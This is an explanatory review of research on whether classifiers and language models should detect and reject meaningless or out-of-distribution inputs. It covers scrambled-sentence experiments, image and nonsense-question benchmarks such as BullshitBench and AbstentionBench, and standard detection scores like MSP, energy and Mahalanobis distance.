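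The other datasets gave similar results. RoBERTa kept between 81% and 88% of its predictions when the words were sorted, and its average confidence across all transformations ranged from 92% to 99%.

In a second human experiment, crowd workers reconstructed 450 ruined inputs as best they could and then labelled them. On MNLI they were right 35% of the time, against 77% for intact pairs. On the opinion task they were right 49% of the time, against 83%. Both results on ruined inputs are close to guessing, but they are averages over all the transformations. People can probably reconstruct a short sorted sentence more easily than one with half its words missing.

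### Do scrambled words still carry evidence?

Gupta and colleagues suspected that the models had learned spurious correlations, accidental links between certain words and certain labels. To test this, they trained models only on shuffled sentences and tested them on normal ones. On MNLI, such a model reached about 97% of the accuracy of one trained on normal text. On the opinion task, the model trained on shuffled sentences got 92% right, compared with 94% for the one trained on normal text.

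Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on the wrong kind of evidence, or at least a kind people wouldn't use. For some tasks that seems too harsh. A film review that contains the word "dull" is probably negative whatever the word order, and that link isn't accidental. The finding resembles Carter and colleagues' result with 51 pixels, where the ruined input is useless to most people but still informative about the label. The answer "entailment" is harder to defend when the hypothesis makes no statement, and the 95% confidence is harder still. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models should reject such inputs, but not everyone agrees.

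Other models behave the same way as RoBERTa. On MNLI, eleven models with different training methods kept between 67% and 76% of their predictions on average. If anything, greater size made this slightly worse, as the large version of BERT kept 69.0% and the small one 67.1%. ESIM kept about three quarters, even though it is designed to read words in sequence. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier and are very small by current standards.

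### Three attempts at a remedy

Gupta and colleagues tried three standard calibration methods on MNLI. All three brought RoBERTa's probabilities on ordinary inputs closer to its actual accuracy, but none made much difference to how often the model kept its prediction on ruined inputs. One of the three, temperature scaling, couldn't have changed any predictions, because it divides all the scores by the same number and so the highest-scoring class stays the same.

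They then compared three ways of getting the model to reject ruined inputs:

- **A threshold.** The model rejects an input if its top probability is too low. This needs no retraining.
- **Entropy training.** The model trains on ruined inputs as well, with a reward for spreading its probability evenly over them, as in Feng and colleagues' formula. It then applies a threshold.
- **An extra class.** The model learns "invalid" as an additional label, with ruined inputs as its examples.

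In the table below, the first number in each pair is the accuracy on intact inputs, where a wrongly rejected input counts as an error. The second is the share of ruined inputs that the model rejected.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Threshold | Entropy training | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 87.3% | 83.4% / 58.0% | 86.1% / 89.2% | 85.4% / 97.1% |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.9% | 88.0% / 54.7% | 89.7% / 93.5% | 90.9% / 98.4% |
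| QQP (paraphrase) | 90.7% | 90.3% / 29.2% | 90.3% / 88.7% | 90.1% / 95.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 89.5% | 89.5% / 36.8% | 88.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 99.8% |
| SST-2 (opinion) | 94.0% | 90.4% / 35.8% | 92.7% / 95.4% | 92.8% / 96.4% |

The threshold alone works badly because confidence is so similar for intact and ruined inputs. On QQP, RoBERTa's average confidence was 98.9% for intact inputs and 98.8% for ruined ones, and the threshold caught only 29% of the ruined ones. On the two inference datasets, the averages were four to six points apart, and the threshold caught more than half of the ruined inputs.

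The extra class rejected at least 95% of the ruined inputs on every dataset and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. But the test inputs came from the same nine transformations used in training, and in real use nobody knows in advance what kinds of meaningless input will arrive.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained models with an "invalid" class on one transformation at a time and tested them on all the others. The results for four of the nine transformations follow.

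| Trained on | Shuffled | Random replacements | Repeated word | Dropped words | Label-typical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted words | 99% | 41% | 77% | 29% | 49% |
| Sorted copy of the premise | 68% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Dropped words | 94% | 83% | 99% | 95% | 42% |
| Label-typical text | 21% | 77% | 65% | 59% | 99% |

A model that has learned to reject sorted sentences also rejects shuffled and reversed ones almost every time. Gupta and colleagues report strong carry-over within each group of transformations, but it is much weaker among those based on gradients than among those that change word order. For example, a model trained on random replacements caught only 19% of sentences with dropped words.

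Dropping words was the best single training method, but the model still missed more than half of the label-typical text. A model trained on sorted copies of the premise detected almost none of it. That model may have learned to detect hypotheses that repeat the premise's words, which would help only with that transformation.

So RoBERTa can learn to reject the kinds of nonsense it is trained on, but the experiments give no reason to expect that it learns to recognise nonsense in general. Similarly, the MNIST classifiers of Nguyen and colleagues learned to reject one batch of static and then accepted the next batch.

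### A recent image benchmark

More recent image classifiers are still poor at rejecting inputs, even when "none of these" is one of their classes. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of used data-centre hardware to help recyclers sort it. The classifiers have 24 classes, such as hard drives, power supplies and network cards, and a 25th class, "none". The training data included 100,000 photographs of other objects, labelled "none".

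Human annotators assigned 2,061 of the 9,761 scored test images to "none". Lobandi and colleagues divided most of these into two groups and gave the average results of five trained classifiers:

| What the image shows | Number of images | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that is not among the 24 classes | 1,146 | 25.9% |
| No hardware | 841 | 46.8% |

The classifiers gave the rest a hardware class. One of them, for instance, took a shelf of boxes for a server chassis.

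Hardware outside the 24 classes is an unseen-class input, and it is unsurprising that a classifier can mistake a router for a network switch. The images without hardware are closer to meaningless input, but most aren't strictly meaningless, because they aren't random noise and someone could add a class for what they show, such as shelves.

The rate for photographs of furniture in general may not be 46.8%. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, had produced the training labels and had also sorted out which images showed hardware before Lobandi and colleagues drew the test set. It had assigned a hardware class to four in five of the images that the annotators later marked as "none", so the test consists largely of pictures that this model had already misclassified, and the classifiers learned from its labels. When Lobandi and colleagues ran the labelling model on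 the test, it rejected only 29.4% of the images without hardware.

People also had trouble deciding whether an image belonged to any of the 24 classes. When one annotator answered "none", a second agreed only 62.3% of the time, and more than half of all disagreements about an image's class were over whether it belonged to any of them. The five classifiers still did far worse, recognising between 33% and 37% of the "none" images.

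### Nonsense questions for language models

A chatbot writes its reply in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it can always reply that a question makes no sense. The explanation that a classifier has to choose something therefore doesn't apply to chatbots.

BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, tests how often language models use this freedom. Its questions ask for things that don't exist, but they are harder to recognise as nonsense than shuffled words because they are grammatical and use real technical terms in a sensible-looking structure. One legal question, for example, depends on the "fiduciary intensity" of paragraphs in a board resolution, which isn't something lawyers measure.

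The second version has 100 questions, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 13 techniques for writing the questions, including inventing a plausible framework and applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every reply. A reply gets 2 points if it clearly rejects the premise, 1 if it raises doubts but goes along with the question anyway, and 0 if it treats the question as valid. The final score is the average of the three grades.

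Arena, a website that compares AI models, published results for 88 configurations, where the same model with more or less reasoning counts as several. The share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%:

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

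The high scores are recent. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43% before the company's next generation pulled ahead. Larger models tend to do better, but size doesn't reliably predict the score. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%.

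By May 2026 the project's table had grown to 156 configurations. The newest entry, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, raised doubts about 39 and accepted 27. On the older set of 55 general questions, it clearly rejected only 8 (15%). Such scores evidently depend a good deal on which questions the test contains.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so the benchmark measures a detection rate but no false alarm rate. A model that called every question nonsense would score 100%. Without a similar set of odd but sensible questions, the table can't show whether the top models can tell the two apart or just object readily. For classifiers, Gupta and colleagues reported both accuracy on intact inputs and the share of nonsense rejected.

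### Does the score reward detection or bluntness?

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a self-published critique of the benchmark's method, examined 8,000 graded replies. It argues that the grading confuses whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it refuses to go along with it. In the "fiduciary intensity" case, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that the phrase isn't a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave the reply 0, the same grade a model gets if it notices nothing.

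To find out how common this is, Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 failed replies for phrases such as "nonsensical" or "not a real concept" and found them in about 6%. Adding words like "metaphor" to the search raised the figure to about 25%, but these words appeared more often in failed replies than in successful ones, so they don't indicate detection.

Even the 6% is rough. The narrow search found its phrases in only a third of the replies the judges graded as clear rejections, though nearly all of those replies must flag the nonsense in some wording. If the search missed flags at the same rate among the failures, the real share would be several times higher.

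The effect on the ranking is still small. Ashita Orbis recalculated the averages, giving a 1 instead of a 0 to every failed reply that contained one of the narrow phrases. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models went from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782. Under the widest definition, OpenAI's reached 0.860, still far below Anthropic's. So the grading treats some models unfairly, but this doesn't explain why some reject so much more nonsense than others.

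The Claude judge graded Claude models slightly lower than the other two judges did, while the GPT judge graded OpenAI's models generously, so favouritism among the judges doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either. The three judges' grades differed, by any amount, on 30% of the replies.

Ashita Orbis concedes that there is also a case for the strict grading. If a patient asks about an invented medical concept and the reply includes a treatment plan, one sentence calling the term unusual does not make the patient any safer.

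Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* summarises the same investigation and says AI coding tools made it cheap enough to carry out. No human annotators checked the phrase searches.

### Does more reasoning help?

Arena reports that most model families other than Anthropic's are worse at noticing a senseless question when they reason at length before answering. It suggests that training in reasoning teaches a model to try to solve whatever problem it gets, without questioning whether it makes sense.

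The results of Ashita Orbis' analysis are more mixed. The analysis compared 25 pairs, each the same model with less and more reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. Ashita Orbis attributes the lower scores to the grading. Reasoning made most models' replies longer, and a long reply is more likely to bury its objection under helpful material. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length can account for only about a seventh of the variation.

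One of the examples doesn't fit this explanation well. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question outright, but with reasoning it called the same question magnificent and set out to answer it using psychology. Ashita Orbis sees a deeper understanding in the second reply, but the quoted passage reads more like the model simply accepted the question.

Another benchmark supports Arena's side. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with questions that have no proper answer. Most of these questions make sense but leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or ask about things that nobody knows. Additional training in reasoning made models 24% less likely on average to withhold an answer, even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.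 A carefully written instruction made models withhold answers more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it cures the underlying inability to judge what can be answered.

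## Should a classifier recognise meaningless inputs?

Several arguments support teaching classifiers to recognise meaningless inputs. Some require only that the classifier be less confident on these inputs, while others require it to reject them outright.

### Is a confident label on static an error?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) treats assigning a class to a meaningless input as an error. It uses the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not put in any of the training categories. A classifier that labels static as a 5 has, on this view, produced a false positive, because it has reported a digit where there is none.

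The right output for a meaningless input depends on the classifier's design. If the classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, Goodfellow and colleagues want all ten to be close to zero. If it uses a softmax, whose probabilities must sum to 1, they would prefer about 10% for each digit. The traditional remedy is to add an extra output for meaningless inputs.

They fed 10,000 pictures of random noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%:

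| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with ten separate outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, which is confident only near particular points | 0% | – |

Softmax explains only part of the problem, because a network with ten separate outputs, which can all be near zero, still classified two thirds of the noise as digits. The noise was also unlike anything a camera could record. The digits' pixel values ran from 0 to 1, while the noise followed a bell curve centred on 0, which put about two thirds of its values outside that range.

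A digit classifier learns p(y | x) from pictures that all show digits, so 93% for "5" can be read as "if this is a digit, it is probably a 5". On this reading, a confident answer for static isn't false, because it only applies to digits. But someone then has to check that the picture shows a digit, and the 93% gives them no reason to check. An even spread has a milder form of the same problem, since 10% for each digit still implies that the picture shows one. Only separate outputs or an extra class can indicate that there is no digit.

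### Failing silently

Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should not fail silently. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, makes the same point about ordinary software. He says that a program that crashes on invalid input is bad, but one that returns a plausible answer is much worse, because the user gets no warning. He imagines a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, that produces random code when the source contains a syntax error. Such a compiler would be a disaster even if it handled correct source code perfectly.

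Davis adds that nobody can foresee where an answer will end up. A mistranslated passage or a misidentified face may be posted online, where other people rely on it without seeing the original input. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent regulatory guidance in the US and the EU highlights the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs.

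This argument implies that the system should give a warning, but any part of the system could give it. A filter in front of the classifier would work as well as a change to the classifier. Low confidence alone may not be enough, because many applications pass on the predicted class and drop the probability. A low probability serves as a warning only when someone sets a threshold and decides what happens below it.

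### Does an unchanged answer show that a model ignored the meaning?

Gupta and colleagues found that most of RoBERTa's predictions stayed the same when they made its input sentences meaningless. They reasoned that a meaningless sentence contains no information about the label, so a reliable model would pick a label at random. They concluded that models like RoBERTa use the wrong information.

However, a sentence with no right label can still carry evidence about the original sentence's label, as the word "dull" does in a film review whose words have been sorted. One classifier might rely only on such words. Another might use word order when the order makes sense and rely on single words when it doesn't. Both would give the sorted review the same label as the original, although only the first ignores word order in normal text.

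Pairs of real sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning would be a better test. "The dog chased the cat" doesn't entail "The cat chased the dog", and a model that ignores word order can't distinguish this pair from a sentence paired with itself.

Davis warns against reading too much into such results in either direction. A system that answers "brown" when asked the colour of a horse that isn't in the picture may still be good at recognising horses and colours. It may only lack a suitable response to unanswerable questions, and schoolchildren guess at trick questions too. Conversely, a system trained to reject such questions may have learned a superficial trick.

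It is also unclear whether learning to reject nonsense improves a model's other abilities. Davis cites work by Mahendru and colleagues in which training on unanswerable questions improved performance on questions requiring compositional reasoning. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, its error rate on digits hardly changed. Noise nudged towards one of the classes still fooled the network, so it had not learned to recognise noise in general.

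### "Meaningless" and "I don't know"

Davis argues that these are different answers and that a good system should be able to give both. His framework uses four sets:

- **X**, the reasonable inputs for the task;
- **I**, all the inputs that the system accepts;
- **Y**, the good answers to reasonable inputs;
- **O**, the outputs that the system can produce.

Training gives the system a function φ(x, y), which scores how good an answer y is for an input x. The system then returns the highest-scoring answer it can produce:

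output = the y in O with the largest φ(x, y)

A classifier produces an output for every input in I, and I is often far larger than X. A chess program, for example, accepts any board on which each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of the twelve kinds of piece, which makes 13⁶⁴ boards. The rules of chess only cover boards on which each player has exactly one king. No move is best on a board with several white kings, but Davis points out that AlphaZero would still output a move.

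If an input is in I but not in X, Davis wants the system to reply that the question is meaningless or that it is impossible to tell. "I don't know" is the right reply in two other situations. In one, φ is low for every available answer, perhaps because the right answer is not in O. In the other, the input is so unlike the training data that there is no reason to trust φ, as when a system trained on photographs receives a line drawing. Davis stresses that φ may not be low in that case, so the system can't rely on its own scores to detect such inputs.

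Applied to the digit classifier, the framework gives these replies:

| Input | Place in the framework | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Static | In I but not in X | "There is no digit here" |
| A scrawl halfway between 1 and 7 | In X, but no answer scores well | "I don't know" |
| A digit made of coloured dots | In X, but unlike the training data | "I don't know" |
| A letter, if the task is to read digits | In I but not in X | "There is no digit here" |
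| A letter, if the task is to read any character | In X, with an answer in Y but not in O | "I don't know" |

The distinction is useful because the replies lead to different actions. A person may be able to read the scrawl, but showing them the static would waste their time. Someone should check the cable instead. Davis similarly notes that a robot that can work out what information it lacks can move its camera to get it. A low top probability doesn't distinguish the scrawl from the static, so this argument supports explicit rejection, preferably with a reason.

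Davis concedes that his framework can't distinguish "impossible to tell" from "meaningless". His list of 13 kinds of unanswerable question about pictures is more precise. It is sensible to ask whether a woman in a picnic photograph has perfect pitch, but the photograph can't show it. "What did the rug eat for lunch?" is nonsense whatever the picture shows. A question about a horse that isn't in the picture has a false premise, and the best reply is to say so. A classifier with a single "invalid" class would give all three the same reply.

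### Are such inputs common enough to matter?

Recognising meaningless inputs isn't always worthwhile. Davis sees no reason for AlphaZero's developers to spend time on impossible board positions, because the program will only ever play real games.

At the other extreme is VizWiz, an app that lets blind people photograph something and ask a question about it. In a collection of 31,173 of these photo-question pairs, 28% of the questions were unanswerable. The share that means nothing at all must be smaller, because many of the photographs were of very poor quality and some recordings had cut off the first words of the question. Meaningless inputs are still an everyday problem for anyone who builds such an app.

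Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is static, and a detector catches it with a false alarm rate of 1%. The detector then rejects about 100 good digits for every picture of static. That is worthwhile only if reading static as a digit does more harm than 100 unnecessary rejections, which might be true for doses of medicine but probably not for page numbers.

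### A question the classifier was never asked

Li and colleagues object that training a classifier only to separate its classes does not require it to learn what lies outside them. To tell cars from trucks, it only needs features that differ between the two. If a dog shares some of the truck's features, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence.

Uncertainty about which known class is right differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class. An ambiguous handwritten digit involves mostly the first kind, while static that the classifier confidently labels a 5 involves mostly the second. Softmax probabilities express only the first kind.

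This is a good reason not to expect an ordinary classifier to recognise nonsense, but it doesn't show that recognition would be useless. Li and colleagues themselves say the most natural correction is to add a class for "anything else", but that this works only if its training examples are representative of later inputs, which is often unrealistic. More encouragingly, Gupta and colleagues found that training on one kind of nonsense can help a model reject others, although how much it helped varied widely.

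A separate check before the classifier might do better. It is easy to build when the reasonable inputs are easy to describe: a chess program could simply count the kings. Nobody can write such a rule for handwritten digits, so there the check has to learn from examples too. It could, for instance, estimate p(x), the probability of a picture under the training distribution, and reject improbable pictures. Li and colleagues argue that this also answers the wrong question. How likely x is to be foreign depends on the ratio

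p(x | foreign) / p(x)

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. A 7 with an elaborate flourish may be rare among digits but rarer still among foreign pictures, in which case rejecting it would be a mistake.

Anthony and colleagues provide some evidence on how well separate checks work. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether 40 detectors could spot photographs that had them. Most detectors were better at spotting marks and charts in colours similar to the lesions, such as red, than in colours such as green or black.

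Three of the five detectors that worked independently of the classifier had AUROCs more than 0.10 lower on the dissimilar colours, so a separate check can have the same weaknesses as one built into the classifier. A detector based on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, was the only one of the 40 whose performance did not drop in any of the three tests on skin photographs. But a photograph of a lesion with ink on it is not meaningless, so the results may not apply to static.

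### Who decides what is meaningless?

Meaning depends partly on the reader. Davis lists questions he can't answer about his picnic photograph, such as what kind of tree a trunk at the edge belongs to, but says a more knowledgeable viewer might be able to answer them. Gupta and colleagues' crowd workers called some unaltered sentences meaningless.

Whether a classifier should recognise meaningless inputs also depends on the task. Davis gives the example of translating a public figure's tweet that contains the word "covfefe". The word means nothing, but readers of the translation may want to know that it was there. Davis is unsure how best to translate it, but thinks that replacing it with something sensible would be a bad choice.

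Borderline cases like these limit how precise a rejection class can be, because its training examples reflect the judgement of whoever labelled them. They don't make static any easier to read as a digit, though, and a developer can still define which inputs are reasonable for a particular task.

### Should a blurred 3 be classified or rejected?

Training a classifier to be cautious can make it worse at recognising its own classes. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about unrelated photographs, its accuracy on altered pictures of its own classes fell by more than 10%. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in an RBF network, which made no errors on noise but had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary digits. They note that such networks generalise poorly to transformed inputs.

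Other results look more favourable. Goodfellow and colleagues' deep network learned to reject random noise without losing accuracy on clean digits, and the extra class lowered the accuracy of Gupta and colleagues' models by at most two percentage points. But both accuracy results are for unaltered inputs, so accuracy on altered inputs may still have fallen.

How much such a loss matters depends on what should happen to altered inputs of known classes, and researchers disagree about that. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), Generalized ODIN was the first method to bring covariate shift into OOD detection, in 2020, and its evaluation counted every altered input as foreign. The usual reason for this view, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, is that covariate shift often lowers a model's performance considerably.

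Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reply that this contradicts the main goal of machine learning, generalising beyond the training data. A system that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from one source's chest X-rays should also work on X-rays from other hospitals. In their digit benchmark, a classifier trained on MNIST has to accept 26,032 digits from photographs of house numbers and 9,298 from another handwriting collection, while rejecting letters, clothes and scenery. A leading detector at the time failed to separate the two groups and accepted nearly everything.

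Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, take the same side, arguing that a blurry dog is still a dog. They found this combined task a significant challenge for every current method. Their formal definition fits their position less well, because it calls a distribution foreign if nearly all of its inputs and labels fall where the training distribution has almost none. If the training photographs were all sharp, very blurry dogs would also count as foreign.

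Anthony and colleagues take the opposite view of photographs with ink on them. Their classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. They conclude that such photographs should be detected, even though each lesion still has a correct diagnosis.

ImageNet-OOD describes a compromise called failure detection, which counts an altered input as ordinary only if the classifier classifies it correctly. A detector therefore isn't penalised for rejecting an altered input that the classifier would have got wrong. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that other recent studies also sort altered inputs case by case, each using its own definition.

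Suppose a classifier receives 100 blurred digits and can read 80 of them correctly. A perfect detector would do the following under each standard:

| Standard | Blurred digits rejected | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every altered input is foreign | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Every altered input of a known class is ordinary | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Only correctly classified inputs are ordinary | 20 | 80 | 0 |

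Failure detection gives the best result for a classifier that is already in use. It works less well as a definition of "foreign", because the same picture can be foreign to one classifier and ordinary to another. It also gives developers no reason to improve the classifier, whereas under the second standard the 20 wrong answers are a fault to correct. A developer can therefore apply the second standard during training, to make the classifier robust to blur, and then use failure detection to reject pictures the finished classifier still can't classify correctly.

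Rejecting static satisfies all three standards, because no classifier can label it correctly and so rejecting it never loses a correct answer. The standards conflict when the training or threshold that makes a system reject static also makes it reject blurred digits.

### Low confidence, rejection and shift detection

A softmax classifier shouldn't put 90% on one label when no label is correct, which is a good argument for low confidence on meaningless inputs. The case for explicit rejection is stronger where answers go straight to users, or where the system needs to respond differently to static and to an ambiguous scrawl. Neither argument requires the classifier itself to reject the input.

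None of the arguments requires shift detection. Each applies to a single picture of static, even if the rest of the stream never changes, and would still apply if static had been in the training distribution from the start. In VizWiz, unanswerable questions are a normal part of the data, so p and q can be identical, with no shift to detect, but the system still shouldn't answer those questions as if they made sense.

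## How can a classifier reject a single input, and where does this fail?

A single-input detector needs a score and a threshold. Developers rarely have a good sample of the foreign inputs the classifier will receive, so they usually set the threshold using ordinary inputs. The score can come from the classifier's outputs, from its intermediate features, or from additional training on foreign examples.

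### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used on handwritten digits:

MSP(x) = the largest of p(1 | x), …, p(K | x)

The system rejects x if the largest of its K class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is low. This requires no retraining, and Li and colleagues still count it among the most competitive methods. But softmax depends only on the differences between the classes' raw scores, so the MSP doesn't reflect how high those scores are overall.

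The energy score keeps that information. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give it as

E(x) = −T log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

where z₁ to z_K are the raw scores and T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the energy is minus the "log-sum-exp", the logarithm of the total by which softmax divides. The system rejects x if the energy is high. Take two inputs to a classifier with two classes:

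| Raw scores | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 95.3% | 4.05 | −4.05 |
| (1, −2) | 95.3% | 1.05 | −1.05 |

If most ordinary inputs have an energy below −3, the system accepts the first input and rejects the second, which no threshold on the MSP could do.

The method works only if foreign inputs have higher energy, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Training on the probabilities doesn't directly control the overall level of the raw scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks is also a problem here, because it shows that each raw score changes linearly far from the training data. If even one score rises, the log-sum-exp rises without limit, and the system accepts the input more readily the further away it is.

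Li and colleagues found that the benefit can be mixed. They tested ResNet-50, a common image classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs. Replacing the MSP with the largest raw score, which is closely related to the energy, reduced the share of texture photographs it accepted from 66% to 54%. But the share rose from 77% to 80% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes.

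### Distance in feature space

Just before the output, a neural network has reduced the input to a list of numbers called features. A feature-based method compares this list with the features of the training data. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

where e(x) is the list of features for x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The system rejects x if d(x) is large.

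Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a class has an average of (0, 0). For an input with features (a, b), the formula reduces to (a/3)² + b². An input at (3, 0) scores 1 and an input at (0, 3) scores 9, although both are three units from the average. A deviation counts for less in a direction where ordinary inputs vary a lot. This is sensible for ordinary inputs, but a foreign input that deviates mainly in such a direction can score low and be missed.

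### Training on outside examples

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside examples. In addition to the usual penalty on ordinary inputs, training minimises a second penalty on each outlier x′:

L = average of −log p(y | x) + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(k | x′)

The sum runs over all K classes, and α sets the weight of the second penalty. With ten classes, that penalty is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier gives each class 10%. It is 4.15 when the classifier gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. After training, the system rejects inputs with a low MSP, as before. Gupta and colleagues' entropy training for scrambled sentences has the same aim.

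The alternative, which Gupta and colleagues also tried, is to add a class meaning "none of these". The classifier then has K + 1 outputs and trains on outliers labelled with the extra class.

| Method | What the score measures | Needs retraining? | Needs foreign examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Whether one known class stands out | No | No |
| Energy | How high the raw scores are overall | No | No |
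| Mahalanobis distance | How far the features are from the nearest class average | No | No |
| Outlier exposure | Whether one known class stands out | Yes | Yes |
| Extra class | Whether the input resembles the training outliers | Yes | Yes |

### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas can't fix these methods. A feature-based score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence-based score measures whether the correct known class is unclear. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

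In one experiment, a ResNet-18 network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes. The Mahalanobis distance detected photographs of dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. As in the earlier example of cars and trucks, the network had learned only the features it needed to distinguish its own classes.

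Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error has this cause in networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary photographs from foreign ones using the networks' features. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it would need the foreign photographs in advance. If even this "oracle" confuses the two groups, the features probably don't contain the difference. The estimate isn't a strict limit, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

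The oracle made mistakes, but the Mahalanobis distance did much worse, so it was failing to use information that the features contained. Li and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features, which add to the distance without helping to separate the groups. When they kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign photographs to choose those directions, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made one network worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals.

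Other studies have found a similar gap. Guglielmo and Masana calculated the energy at every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Choosing the best layer for each foreign dataset, instead of always using the output layer, raised the average AUROC from 0.912 to 0.960 on very different images and from 0.876 to 0.903 on similar ones. But no single layer was best for every dataset, and some layers gave foreign images lower energy than ordinary ones. Combining all the layers without knowledge of the foreign data gave at best 0.890 and 0.851, which is worse than using the output layer alone.

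*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) used another kind of feature, which records how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier trained with labelled foreign examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples matched it.

### Unclear labels and clear mistakes

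Confidence-based scores can lead to rejecting ordinary inputs whose labels are unclear, or accepting foreign inputs that closely resemble one known class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. The classifiers were also about as confident on photographs of striped textures as on ordinary photographs, and detection there was close to chance.

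Li and colleagues then tested 14 pretrained models on three foreign datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, the MSP accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones on average. Three other scores based on the outputs also accepted more than 60% on average.

The same study also found high acceptance rates for text. A version of BART, a language model, trained on the MNLI dataset for natural language inference accepted 95% to 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, another inference dataset, and 83% to 88% of those in QNLI, which comes from a question-answering test. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a fault. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, but it uses the same three labels as MNLI, so one of the classifier's labels is correct for each pair and accepting the pairs is arguably right.

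### Which remedies help?

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, including adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis distance after putting both on the same scale. This improved texture detection for some models but brought no clear advantage on the other two datasets. The combined score can't separate a dog from a cat if the model gives them the same features, because its outputs for them are then the same too.

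**Disagreement between models.** Another approach trains several networks and measures how far their predictions differ. Two networks disagree if one gives "cat" 90% and the other gives "truck" 90%, whereas if both give each class 50%, their predictions match and the input looks ambiguous. Only disagreement suggests that the training data left the answer open, so it seems a better sign of a foreign input than shared uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though foreign inputs can still occur. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse.

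That experiment varied only the network's last, linear layer, which enough data can determine almost completely. Separately trained networks can agree on all the training data and still disagree on other inputs, so the objection may be weaker for them.

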